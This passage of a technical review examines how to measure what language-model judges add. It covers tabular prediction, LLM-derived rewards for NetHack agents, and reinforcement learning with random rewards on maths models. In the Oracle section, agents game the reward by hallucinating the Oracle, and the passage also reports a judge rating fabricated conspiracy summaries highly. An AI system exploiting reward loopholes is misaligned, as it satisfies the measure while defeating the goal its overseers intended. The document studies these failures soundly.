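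| Dataset | Content sensitivity | Predictive utility | Harm from alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |
| Jungle | +0.230 | +0.025 | +0.206 |
| Mean of nine datasets | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |

On Credit-g, the real names made no detectable difference compared with generic labels. Shuffling the names hurt, however, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the real names help. On Bank, the real names clearly helped compared with generic labels, but shuffled names did even better, so a test that relied on shuffling would have missed the benefit.

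The preservation requirement also matters. TabLLM reports that, on Credit-g, the model scored 0.13 higher when it saw only the values than when it also saw the names. But removing the names had also removed the layout that marked each value as a separate field. With the layout kept, the difference almost disappeared.

Content sensitivity also depends on how the content is altered. In an experiment on two national health surveys, Sheem and colleagues gave a program rules about which quantities rise together, such as age and blood pressure. Measured in standard deviations of the predicted quantity, the error with the correct rules was 0.183 lower than with reversed rules, but 0.001 higher than with randomly chosen rules. Predictive utility was −0.002 in both cases, because neither the correct rules nor the reference had changed.

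The predictive utility of the same knowledge also varies with how the generic labels are assigned and how many labelled examples the model receives. The researchers tried 24 ways of assigning the labels to TabLLM's columns, all of which met the three requirements. Average utility across the nine datasets was positive every time, but on Jungle it ranged from −0.020 to +0.083. Utility also shrank as the model received more labelled examples, from +0.088 with none to +0.007 with 512. In other experiments in the study, the reference condition improved much faster than the intended one as examples were added, which suggests that utility shrank because the program could learn from the examples what the human knowledge would have supplied.

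Sheem and colleagues then checked 25 published comparisons from nine studies. In 18 of them, the original researchers explicitly claimed that the knowledge improved prediction. One of the 18 had a control that isolated this effect, 11 failed at least one requirement, and the other six were described too incompletely to tell. The knowledge may well have helped in all 18 cases. The sample is too small and selective to show how common inadequate controls are. Preservation was also difficult to judge. The two coders at first agreed on it in only 15 of the 25 comparisons, and went through them all again with a more detailed checklist.

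### From tables to rewards

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any measure of performance, including a game-playing agent's points. The three requirements also apply. Comparing Motif with an agent trained on points alone fails the preservation requirement, because that agent lacks much more than Llama 2's preferences.

An experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters when a system acts on a judge's output. A language model wrote text to satisfy a set of constraints and then revised it. The first draft satisfied 84% of the constraints. Revising with comments from a judge that had not seen the task lowered this to 70%, while revising with only an instruction to revise raised it to 87%. Revising with a perfect list of the failures raised it to 90%. The perfect list seems to be worth six percentage points when compared with the first draft, but it is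 worth three when compared with the instruction alone.

Some of this does not carry over from predictors to agents. A predictor can learn to ignore a useless column, and Xu and colleagues require every family to contain predictors that ignore the input, which is why usable information is never negative. An agent cannot ignore its reward, because the reward defines what it is trying to achieve. The reward also determines which situations the agent gets into, and so what it can learn from. Reversed preferences would lead a NetHack agent to seek out danger, and the resulting harm could far exceed any benefit from the real preferences.

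A neutral reward is also harder to find than a neutral name. Giving the same positive reward at every step encourages the agent to stay alive as long as possible, so it isn't neutral, even though it may seem to remove the judge's opinion. Giving no reward removes the judge's opinion, but also everything else in the reward. Rewarding all messages equally while keeping the count comes closer to a fair reference for Motif, though it still encourages the agent to seek out messages.

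The amount of training also matters. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes the usual pattern when a system trains against a fixed, learned reward model. The reward keeps rising, while the quality it is supposed to measure peaks and then falls. A judge's predictive utility could therefore be positive after a short run and negative after a long one, so any single figure should be reported with the length of training.

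Rewards probably have an effect similar to that of labelled examples. An agent has less to gain from a judge if it gets frequent, informative rewards from the task itself or already knew how to do most of the task. A small utility in such a system would not mean that the judge's verdicts were poor.

### Claims in order of strength

"The judge contributes judgment" can stand for several claims, and each needs a different comparison.

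| Claim | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. The output depends on the judge | The judge's verdicts against altered ones, such as scrambled or reversed verdicts |
| 2. The judge improves the result | The judge's verdicts against a reference condition that meets the three requirements |
| 3. The judge adds something that the features do not already give | The judge against the best simple rule that uses the same features, with limits on the rule and on the labels used to fit it |
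| 4. The judge's addition does not rest on people's hints or wording | The same facts with neutral names, different wording or no hints |
| 5. The judge's verdicts hold where nobody built the features | Raw observations from a new setting, with the right verdicts established independently |

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. On Credit-g, the equivalent of the first claim was true of the column names, but the equivalent of the second was not. The second claim could be true of a judge without the third being true, if counting new messages worked just as well. The third could also be true because the judge combines features in a way that no simple rule can, while the judge still depends entirely on people having chosen the right features, as GPT-4 may have done in Eureka.

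A fair test of the fifth claim would keep the facts and remove only the human preparation, for example by giving the judge the raw screen instead of a caption. Testing a judge without the source material removes the facts too, so poor results there may look like evidence against the claim but don't test it fairly. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) reports that a language-model judge without access to the original material sometimes ranked problematic text above honest work, by 1.69 standard deviations for peer reviews of research papers. The judges that Kumar and colleagues tested without the source also lacked the facts.

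Another result in the same work is more worrying because the judge did have the original material. It gave an average score of 0.703 to news summaries with invented conspiracy theories and 0.234 to summaries written by people. Checking the judge's verdicts against its own scores would have revealed nothing wrong, so the fifth comparison needs right answers from another source.

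## Replacing the judge with a simpler rule: the NetHack experiments

Testing the third claim, that the judge adds something the features do not already give, means comparing the judge with a simple rule. NetHack is a good place to look for such comparisons. Two teams have trained agents to play it using a language model as judge, and both also tried simpler substitutes for the judge while keeping much of the system the same.

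### Motif in detail

Klissarov and colleagues began with about ten million screens from recorded games. They drew 500,000 pairs and had the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) compare the messages in each pair. The prompt asked Llama 2 to describe what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then choose the better one or neither. About 90% of the replies contained a usable answer.

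For each pair, let $w$ be 1 if Llama 2 chose message $a$, 0 if it chose $b$, and ½ if it chose neither. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

$$-\,w\log P(a\succ b)-(1-w)\log P(b\succ a)$$

$P$ is the probability that the scores imply, so the loss is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the choice Llama 2 made. Klissarov and colleagues then rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They set the threshold $\epsilon$ at the median score and the exponent on the count $N$ at 3. At each step, the agent's total reward is

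$$0.1\cdot r_{\text{int}}+c\cdot r_{\text{task}}$$

where $r_{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward after the threshold and the count, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward from the game. The weight $c$ is 0.1 when the task is to collect points, and 10 when the game rewards only reaching a goal. Setting it to 0 leaves the intrinsic reward alone.

With an exponent of 3, the second appearance of a message in a game earns an eighth of the first reward, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. However often the message returns, its total reward never exceeds about 1.2 times the first. Motif therefore comes close to rewarding the agent once per game for each different message that Llama 2 favors. That makes it partly a *novelty bonus*, a reward for meeting something new, which doesn't require a language model.

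Besides writing the game's messages and designing the threshold and the count, people contributed in other ways:

- The default prompt tells Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, and names killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as ways to do it.
- The recorded games came from agents trained on the game's points, so the scoring system influenced which messages Llama 2 compared.
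- Klissarov and colleagues chose the weights on the two rewards. They also worked around a fault in the eat command, which failed on most of the items the agent carried.

The quality of the recorded games mattered little. Klissarov and colleagues discarded every pair that included a screen from a game scoring above 700 points, and the trained agent did almost as well as before. Its performance collapsed only when they lowered the limit to 400, which left a few tens of thousands of pairs.

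### Taking Llama 2 out

The most direct control dropped Llama 2's feedback and gave every message a score of 1. Klissarov and colleagues say this removed only the language model, so they presumably kept the message count. If so, the control was purely a novelty bonus for messages, which is close to the reference condition that Motif needs.

They compared Motif with this control and with three published novelty methods on three tasks: collecting points, reaching the stairs on the fourth level, and finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Motif easily collected the most points, and none of the alternatives significantly improved on training with points alone. Some alternatives helped with the stairs, but only when combined with the game's own reward. None of the alternatives made meaningful progress on finding the Oracle.

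So novelty alone does not seem to explain Motif's results. But scoring everything 1 also rewards the agent for bumping into a wall. Someone who had played NetHack for an afternoon could do better with a short list of promising words, and this control does not measure how much better.

Other ablations kept Llama 2 and changed another part of the method. Removing the count, a line of arithmetic that people had added, broke the method on the points task. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is sensible for a human player, but the action set for this task gave the agent no way to use such objects, so it looped endlessly trying to.

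Removing the sentence of hints from the prompt hurt performance much less. The agent still scored well without any reward from the game, although restoring the hints improved its score significantly. The prompt still named the game, and Llama 2 evidently contained enough information about NetHack to infer some of what matters. When Klissarov and colleagues asked about the game, Llama 2 fully described the goal and the main difficulties, whereas FLAN-T5 XXL, another language model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

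They also tried smaller versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With larger models, the agent reached the stairs on the third level more often. On the Oracle task, the 70-billion-parameter model's reward led to success much more consistently than the other two. The messages, the threshold and the count were the same for all three models, so the three should have done equally well if only the appearance of a message had mattered.

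### Steering and the pet

Klissarov and colleagues could also steer the agent by adding an instruction to the prompt. They compared the result with that from the prompt without hints.

| Instruction | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | Levels descended | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

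Unlike a constant score, a list of words can reflect an instruction if somebody rewrites the list, and "gold pieces" would be an obvious entry for the first row. But a list would probably miss events that only lead to gold. Under the gold instruction, messages about doors also rose in the ranking, and there may well be gold behind a door. The default prompt doesn't mention doors, yet "The door opens." was among the best-ranked messages under it, which reflects the same kind of knowledge as knowing what a key is for.

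Some of the other rankings seem to reflect less judgment. "It's a wall." was also near the top, and Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages. Under the combat instruction, the reward model began to favour the message that checks whether the player really wants to attack the little dog, the player's own pet. Scoring messages with a keyword list that included "attack" would lead to the same mistake.

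How often agents killed their pet is further evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Killing the pet earns points, and agents trained on points killed it 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone did so 33.4% of the time, give or take 25 percentage points. The reward model scored messages about kicking the kitten near the bottom, but the threshold turns low scores into zero, so the agent received no penalty for them. Motif's agents may have spared the pet more often simply because their reward didn't include the points for killing it. The agent with a score of 1 for every message would be a better comparison, since its reward doesn't include those points either.

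### The Oracle and the reworded prompt

In the Oracle task, Llama 2's preferences changed the agent's behaviour in a way nobody had planned. The game's reward checks only whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent. When Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on both this reward and Motif's, the agents often succeeded but almost never went past the first level.

Instead, the agents survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. They killed and ate it, then stood beside another monster. To a hallucinating player, monsters keep changing their appearance, and eventually this one looked like the Oracle. Pressing Enter changes the appearance without using a turn, so the agents could wait without being attacked.

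Neither reward produced this trick by itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, notes that earlier algorithms had not found the trick and suggests that a more capable search exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. Llama 2 probably contributed to the agent's survival skills, but a high success rate on this task was not evidence that Llama 2's preferences led towards the Oracle.

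A new prompt with nearly the same meaning stopped the trick. It used "messages" instead of "descriptions", referred to improvement instead of progress, and included a request for Llama 2 to comment on uncertainty. Agents trained with this prompt went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. On the points task, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts.

Two versions of the same judge can tie on one task and produce quite different agents on another, so any comparison of a judge with a simple rule should cover several wordings of the judge's prompt and include watching what the agents do. It also helps to close the loophole, as Klissarov and colleagues did by running a version of the task that rejects a hallucinated Oracle. Agents with both rewards still solved it, though less often.

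### ONI and its lookup table

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), Zheng, Henaff and colleagues built a system called ONI that doesn't use Motif's recorded games. A language model labels messages while the agent plays, and the reward changes as the labels arrive. Zheng and colleagues point out that Motif's recordings came from an agent that had already trained on points for a billion steps, so doing without them removes a substantial human contribution.

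Their judge was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Over a typical run of two billion steps, it labelled about 810,000 messages. ONI can turn its output into a reward in three ways, all of which keep Motif's division by $N^3$:

- A lookup table stores a yes or no for each message, according to whether the model found it helpful. The agent receives 1 for a yes and 0 for a no or for a message without a label.
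- A classifier, a small network, learns from the same labels and can also rate messages that the model has not labelled.
- A ranking model learns from pairs, as in Motif.

The classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well. The lookup table often came close to the classifier, which was slightly but consistently better. Ranking did not significantly outperform the classifier, even though it can express degrees of approval. A yes or no for each message therefore seems to capture most of Llama's useful contribution on these tasks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks take place early in the game, where the same few kinds of message recur.

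They also tried discarding most of the labels. When they kept only one in a hundred, the lookup table's performance fell sharply, but the classifier's held up. One per cent of 810,000 labels is about 8,000, which a NetHack player could write in about three working days at ten seconds each. The estimate is rough, because the number of labels per run depends on the hardware, and the player would have to label the messages that came up during training. But it suggests that on tasks like these, the language model saved a few days of an informed person's time.

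Which messages the judge received could matter as much as the judge itself. In the ranking version, agents failed to learn when each distinct message entered the pool only once, but they learned when repeats were kept, with the same language model and prompt. Zheng and colleagues think that without repeats, common messages such as the blank one came up too rarely for the reward model to score them reliably.

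They also reran Motif's own code with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The two did not differ significantly on points or on the Oracle task, though five runs per model could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the contrast with Llama 2 is striking. A plausible explanation is that judging these messages takes some knowledge of NetHack, which the smaller Llama 3.1 model already had.

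### The bag of words

The most revealing substitute in ONI's experiments uses no large language model at all. It starts from *word vectors*, fixed lists of numbers in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. Adding up the vectors of all the words in a text gives one vector for the whole text. The sum ignores the order of the words, which is why researchers call this a *bag of words*. The reward for a message $c$ is

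$$\frac{1}{N^{3}}\cdot\frac{e(c)\cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c)\rVert\,\lVert e(g)\rVert}$$

where $e(c)$ is the vector for the message and $e(g)$ the vector for a sentence stating the goal. The second fraction measures similarity. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

On the standard tasks, agents trained with this reward closely tracked or matched those trained with Motif and ONI, even though the formula behind it cannot parse a sentence. The language model therefore seems to have mostly passed on human engineering in these tasks. The goal sentence was the same one that gives Motif's default prompt its hints. People had already named monsters, gold and stairs in it, and the game's messages use many of the same words.

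The explanation may be even simpler. Word vectors summed over two ordinary English texts tend to resemble each other whatever the texts are about, so the similarity may be fairly high for nearly every message. The reward would then be little more than a novelty bonus that is slightly larger for messages about gold and monsters. Giving every message a score of 1 would test this, but Zheng and colleagues did not include that baseline. A constant score did poorly in Motif's experiments, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because ONI's agents had extra ready-made actions for eating, drinking potions, improving skills and casting spells.

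The bag-of-words reward again needed the count. Without it, the success rate was zero on all three tasks that Zheng and colleagues tried. They had adapted the reward from ELLM, an earlier method that doesn't include a count. If they had left ELLM unchanged, ONI would have beaten it by a wide margin, and the language model would have seemed indispensable.

### Opposite goals

Zheng and colleagues also devised a test that the bag of words was likely to fail. The first goal was to collect gold but not kill monsters, and the second was to kill monsters but not collect gold. The agents received no reward from the game. The bag-of-words agents collected nearly the same amount of gold and killed nearly the same number of monsters under both goals. The language-model agents concentrated on gold under the first goal and on fighting under the second.

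Both goal sentences mention gold, killing monsters and the dungeon, and they differ mainly in which of these comes after the word "never". Adding up the vectors loses that information, which explains the failure.

But the comparison was uneven. ONI's prompt contains four example messages with the correct labels, which people changed by hand for each goal. For the combat goal, the example about killing a goblin is labeled helpful and the one about finding five gold pieces is labeled unhelpful. For the gold goal, these labels are swapped. The language model thus received the correct answers for examples of the two kinds of message that mattered most, while the bag of words received only the goal sentence.

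A slightly better rule might also have passed. Somebody could split the goal into a wanted part $g^{+}$ and an unwanted part $g^{-}$, and reward the difference in similarity:

$$\text{sim}(c,g^{+})-\text{sim}(c,g^{-})$$

A person would have to do the splitting, but that is no more work than relabelling the examples.

Motif's steering results are cleaner evidence on this point. Its prompts contained the same kind of prohibition and no labelled examples, yet steering with them roughly doubled the gold or more than doubled the kills. Llama 2 could therefore act on the instruction as written. Nobody seems to have tested whether a rule with a split goal could have the same effect.

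### Plain captions without a goal

Motif's judge had messages about notable events and a prompt that either stated the goal or named a game whose goal is well known. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) tried the method without these advantages in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent carries out instructions such as picking up an object or unlocking a door. The captions listed the objects in view, the distance to each and the action the agent took. The judge, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, compared 5,000 pairs of captions in each training environment without seeing the agent's instruction.

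The reward model trained on these choices predicted held-out ones with an accuracy of 50.2%, no better than chance. In 78.8% of its answers, the language model referred to a task or goal that nobody had given it. In one pair, the agent saw the same scene both times, but did nothing the first time and tried to pick up the object in front of it the second time. The language model preferred doing nothing, on the grounds that picking things up does not help in a "goto" task, although the instruction could just as well have been to pick something up.

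Dai and colleagues contrast this with the game in which Motif first worked, where events such as losing health or gaining resources are good or bad under almost any goal. That game was NetHack, not Crafter as they write, but their argument applies to NetHack too. A door opening or a monster dying is usually good in NetHack, whereas whether turning left is good in BabyAI depends on the stated goal.

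The experiment suggests that Motif's success depended heavily on what people had put into the messages and the prompt. It cannot show which of the two mattered more, because both changed at once. The 50.2% measures how well the reward model could predict the language model's choices, not whether those choices were right. The reward model seems to have received the grid but not the action. If so, it could not have distinguished two cases that differed only in the action, even if the language model's choices were consistent.

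*MaestroMotif*, a 2025 successor to Motif, instead requires more human input. People describe each skill they want in words, and the language model's feedback turns each description into a separate reward. This may well produce better agents, but people also deserve more of the credit for them.

### A ladder of replacement judges

The NetHack experiments suggest a general method. An investigator replaces the judge with a series of substitutes, from the crudest to the most capable, while keeping the captions, the count and the training the same. The table lists seven levels.

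| Replacement | How it scores a message | What the original judge shows by beating it | Result in NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same score every time | More than the presence of a message matters | No clean test without the count |
| Count | The same score, shrinking with repetition | More than novelty matters | Clearly worse than Motif, if the count stayed in place |
| Keyword | A score if the message contains a listed word | A few words chosen by people are not enough | No result |
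| Bag of words | Similarity to a goal sentence | The general topic is not enough | Close to Motif on standard tasks, failed on opposite goals |
| Lookup table | A stored yes or no | Degrees of approval or unseen messages matter | Nearly as good as a classifier |
| Small language model | Its own verdict | A cheap model's knowledge is not enough | Worse than a large one with Llama 2, no clear difference with Llama 3.1 |
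| Large language model | Its own verdict | (The judge under test) | Motif's original result |

In ONI, a language model filled in the lookup table, so the table's success shows that the processing can be simple but does not show that the judge is unnecessary. A table meant to replace the judge should hold labels written by people, and the investigator should report how many they wrote.

Comparing the judge with a weak simple rule makes the judge look better, because its contribution is measured as the difference between the two scores. In an invented example, agents score 1,000 points with the judge, 400 with a constant and 900 with a list of keywords. The same judge then seems to be worth 600 points against the constant but only 100 against the list. The count had a similar effect in ONI, where the same bag of words either came close to the judge or failed completely, depending on the count.

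Poor tuning can weaken a rung just as much. Zheng and colleagues found that their lookup table and classifier worked best with a small weight on the intrinsic reward for collecting points, and a weight four or five times larger for the other tasks. A rule run with the weight chosen for the judge may lose for that reason alone. Klissarov and colleagues tuned the weights for the novelty methods they compared with Motif, and every rung should get the same tuning.

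A tie between the judge and a simpler rule needs as much scrutiny as a win for either. The bag of words matched the language models on tasks where fighting, collecting gold and exploring all help, so almost any reward for those activities would do. Their performance differed on the opposite goals because one of the activities had become harmful. An investigator should therefore include at least one task on which the simple rules are expected to fail, and report the simplest method that matches the judge on each task. For ONI's standard tasks, that is the bag of words or something simpler. For the opposite goals, it is a small language model, unless the rule with a split goal works.

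A keyword rule is the most obvious comparison still missing, and a first test would take little work. Klissarov and colleagues released their message pairs with the choices made by all three Llama 2 models and under each prompt. Anyone can write a list of keywords, apply it to the same pairs, and count how often it agrees with the largest model. A natural baseline is how often the smallest model agrees with the largest. The test should also include a rule that always picks the longer message, given the bias that Klissarov and colleagues noticed.

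Agreement on pairs is only a first check, because the threshold makes many disagreements harmless. If a rule and Llama 2 differ over which of two bad messages is worse, the agent gets no reward for either. A rule could also differ from Llama 2 fairly often and still produce an equally good agent, so testing the promising rules would require running the full training with each one.

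## Testing whether the agent improves under random rewards

The NetHack agents had to learn nearly everything from their rewards, but a language model may already have the skill its training is meant to teach. It may fail a problem it could solve, perhaps because it uses a clumsy method or keeps writing after reaching the answer. Almost any training that changes such habits could raise its score, and the judge would get credit for a skill the model already had.

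An investigator can replace the judge's reward with a *random reward*, such as a coin flip that ignores what the agent did. If the agent improves about as much as before, the improvement did not depend on the judge's information.

### Running the control

The best-known experiments of this kind use a simple judge, a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. The control works the same way for a language-model judge, because the training algorithm receives only a number in either case.

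The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. GRPO then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give values of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If every answer gets the same reward, all the values are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A constant reward, which acted as a novelty bonus in NetHack, would therefore simply switch the training off here.

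Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious Rewards* that when a good model is trained with random rewards, most of the answers penalised are right, just like most of those rewarded. The two effects cancel on average, so the model's high share of right answers does not explain why random rewards would help it.

For a fair comparison, the runs with the judge and those with random rewards must start from the same model and use the same questions, number of updates and settings. Each type of reward needs several runs with different random seeds, because chance affects the results more when the reward is random. The investigator should also test the model before training, because random rewards can make it worse, and without a starting score that harm would look like a benefit of the judge.

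Mao and colleagues prove that coin-flip rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If nothing else in the training depends on the answer checker, replacing the checker would leave the training unchanged. But people can still pass on information about the right answers through their own choices. Mao and colleagues chose some of their settings after 1,224 exploratory runs, and they note that their proof does not cover earlier choices of this kind. Picking the best of eight finished runs also passes on information, at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, though even one bit is enough to choose an excellent run over a useless one.

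### The gains on Qwen2.5-Math

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps under each of several rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before training, it solved 49.4% of them.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the reference answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
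| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a boxed expression | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Rewarding incorrect answers produced a larger gain than random rewards, but that reward still carries some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that the model had to reason fairly well to reach them. Random rewards still worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, although the model improved at different speeds.

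The effect mostly failed to appear outside the Qwen family. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models gained little from the random, incorrect and format rewards, or got worse. Both OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard school competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

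Shao and colleagues attribute the contrast between model families at least partly to differences in the models' original training. Much of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from writing Python code more often. Before the reward-based training, the model already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the answers without code. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged over the reward types, questions on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

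Shao and colleagues brought out the same habit without any training. When they made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu conclude that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a few worked examples in its prompt, since that baseline needs no training.

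### Clipping in the training algorithm

Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues base their explanation on *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change the model. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has risen by 20% of its old value, the algorithm stops pushing it up. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that ceiling at 2.4%, but a token at 85% never reaches it, because the ceiling would be 102%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. This helps Qwen2.5-Math, whose habit of writing code works well. It would not help OLMo2-7B-SFT, which wrote code in 98% of its answers but got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the rest.

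Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added about 21 points with clipping, but gave no robust improvement in 650 steps without it. Two of their three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those runs differed from the clipped runs in more than clipping. The third way, switching clipping off in the code, gave erratic results, and some seeds reached high accuracy.

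Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived a limit on the size of the clipping effect and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They found that clipping makes a model more deterministic, which does not by itself make it more accurate. Mao and colleagues found that gains can occur without clipping. In one set of 55 runs, no token ever left the range that clipping allows, yet one run with random rewards rose from 16% to 85.5%. Clipping may still make the gains more dependable.

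### Contaminated test data

Qwen2.5-Math may also have been trained on the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 from the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. Training could then raise the score by making the model more likely to output memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems. Scores on them rose steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones.

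*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had learned to solve.

Contamination probably explains part of the gain on MATH-500, and the small gains on AIME 2025 support this explanation. But it cannot explain every case. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models, which seem to have memorised little of MATH-500, and Mao and colleagues found gains on arithmetic problems they generated themselves. The Llama result conflicts with Shao and colleagues' experiments. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping and models, and describes the question as open.

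### Fewer wrongly rewarded answers

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how often the model is already right. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, and a coin flip decides whether to reward each one. If 12 answers are right, the flips will reward about two wrong ones. If only four are right, they will reward about six wrong ones. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to a stronger model, leaving it more room to improve.

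Mao and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using two *checkpoints*, or saved copies, of OLMo-2. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a selected mixture that included school mathematics. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and both then trained on each set. The same coin flips decided the rewards for both, so within each set the two models had the same number of wrongly rewarded answers. Mao and colleagues ran each combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times.

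| Answers written by | Model trained | Starting score | Mean gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers, so something about the learner matters. But a few very good runs account for much of the difference. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained more in only six of the 16 pairs of runs and less in nine. Of six statistical tests planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it measured the size of the change regardless of direction. The experiment also used a fixed set of answers, whereas Chen and colleagues' theory concerns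 a model that keeps writing new ones.

The original scoring also understated the earlier checkpoint's arithmetic ability. That checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the second. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the next "Question:", the earlier checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, compared with 14.5% for the later one. The later checkpoint still improved, to 38% or 39% on average, while the earlier one got worse, so the difference between the learners remains.

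### Dormant ability

Mao and colleagues' explanation is that a model can have a *dormant* ability, one it does not yet use reliably, and that training can bring it out without any information about which answers are right. They took checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's development and trained each one separately with correct rewards and with random rewards.

| Checkpoint | Starting score | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
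|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens later | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |

The last figure comes mainly from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59% and 77.5%. The effect also did not last. The mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across the 12 checkpoints from this later phase, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The comparison was not perfectly matched either, because the random-reward runs had an extra term in their training objective. The extra term seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 79.5 against 4.3.

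In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from the end of the later phase, which scored 20.5%, and trained it with random rewards on five kinds of input text. The first four kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning.

| Training input | Runs | Best final score | Mean final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
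| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with shuffled words | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

In one run, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% even though the model had no real problem to solve and its rewards carried no information. Without the instruction, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to make the model attempt mathematics, which gives the random updates relevant behaviour to strengthen.

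With random tokens and the instruction, the best runs improved, but the average model finished below its starting score, and twice as many runs collapsed as gained more than 10 points. There is strong evidence that the instruction makes the model change more, but only weak evidence that it makes improvement more likely, since four successes in 32 runs with it against none without it could easily be chance. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, because Mao and colleagues removed digits and words such as "solve" only from the set used without the instruction.

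Some of the gains may come from how the models present their answers more than from better arithmetic. Across the OLMo-2 checkpoints, 15 runs with random rewards finished at 50% or higher. All 15 fell below 50% when Mao and colleagues required the answer on a separate line in the format given in the prompt. The models gave more right answers, but often not in that format.

### What a gain under random rewards means

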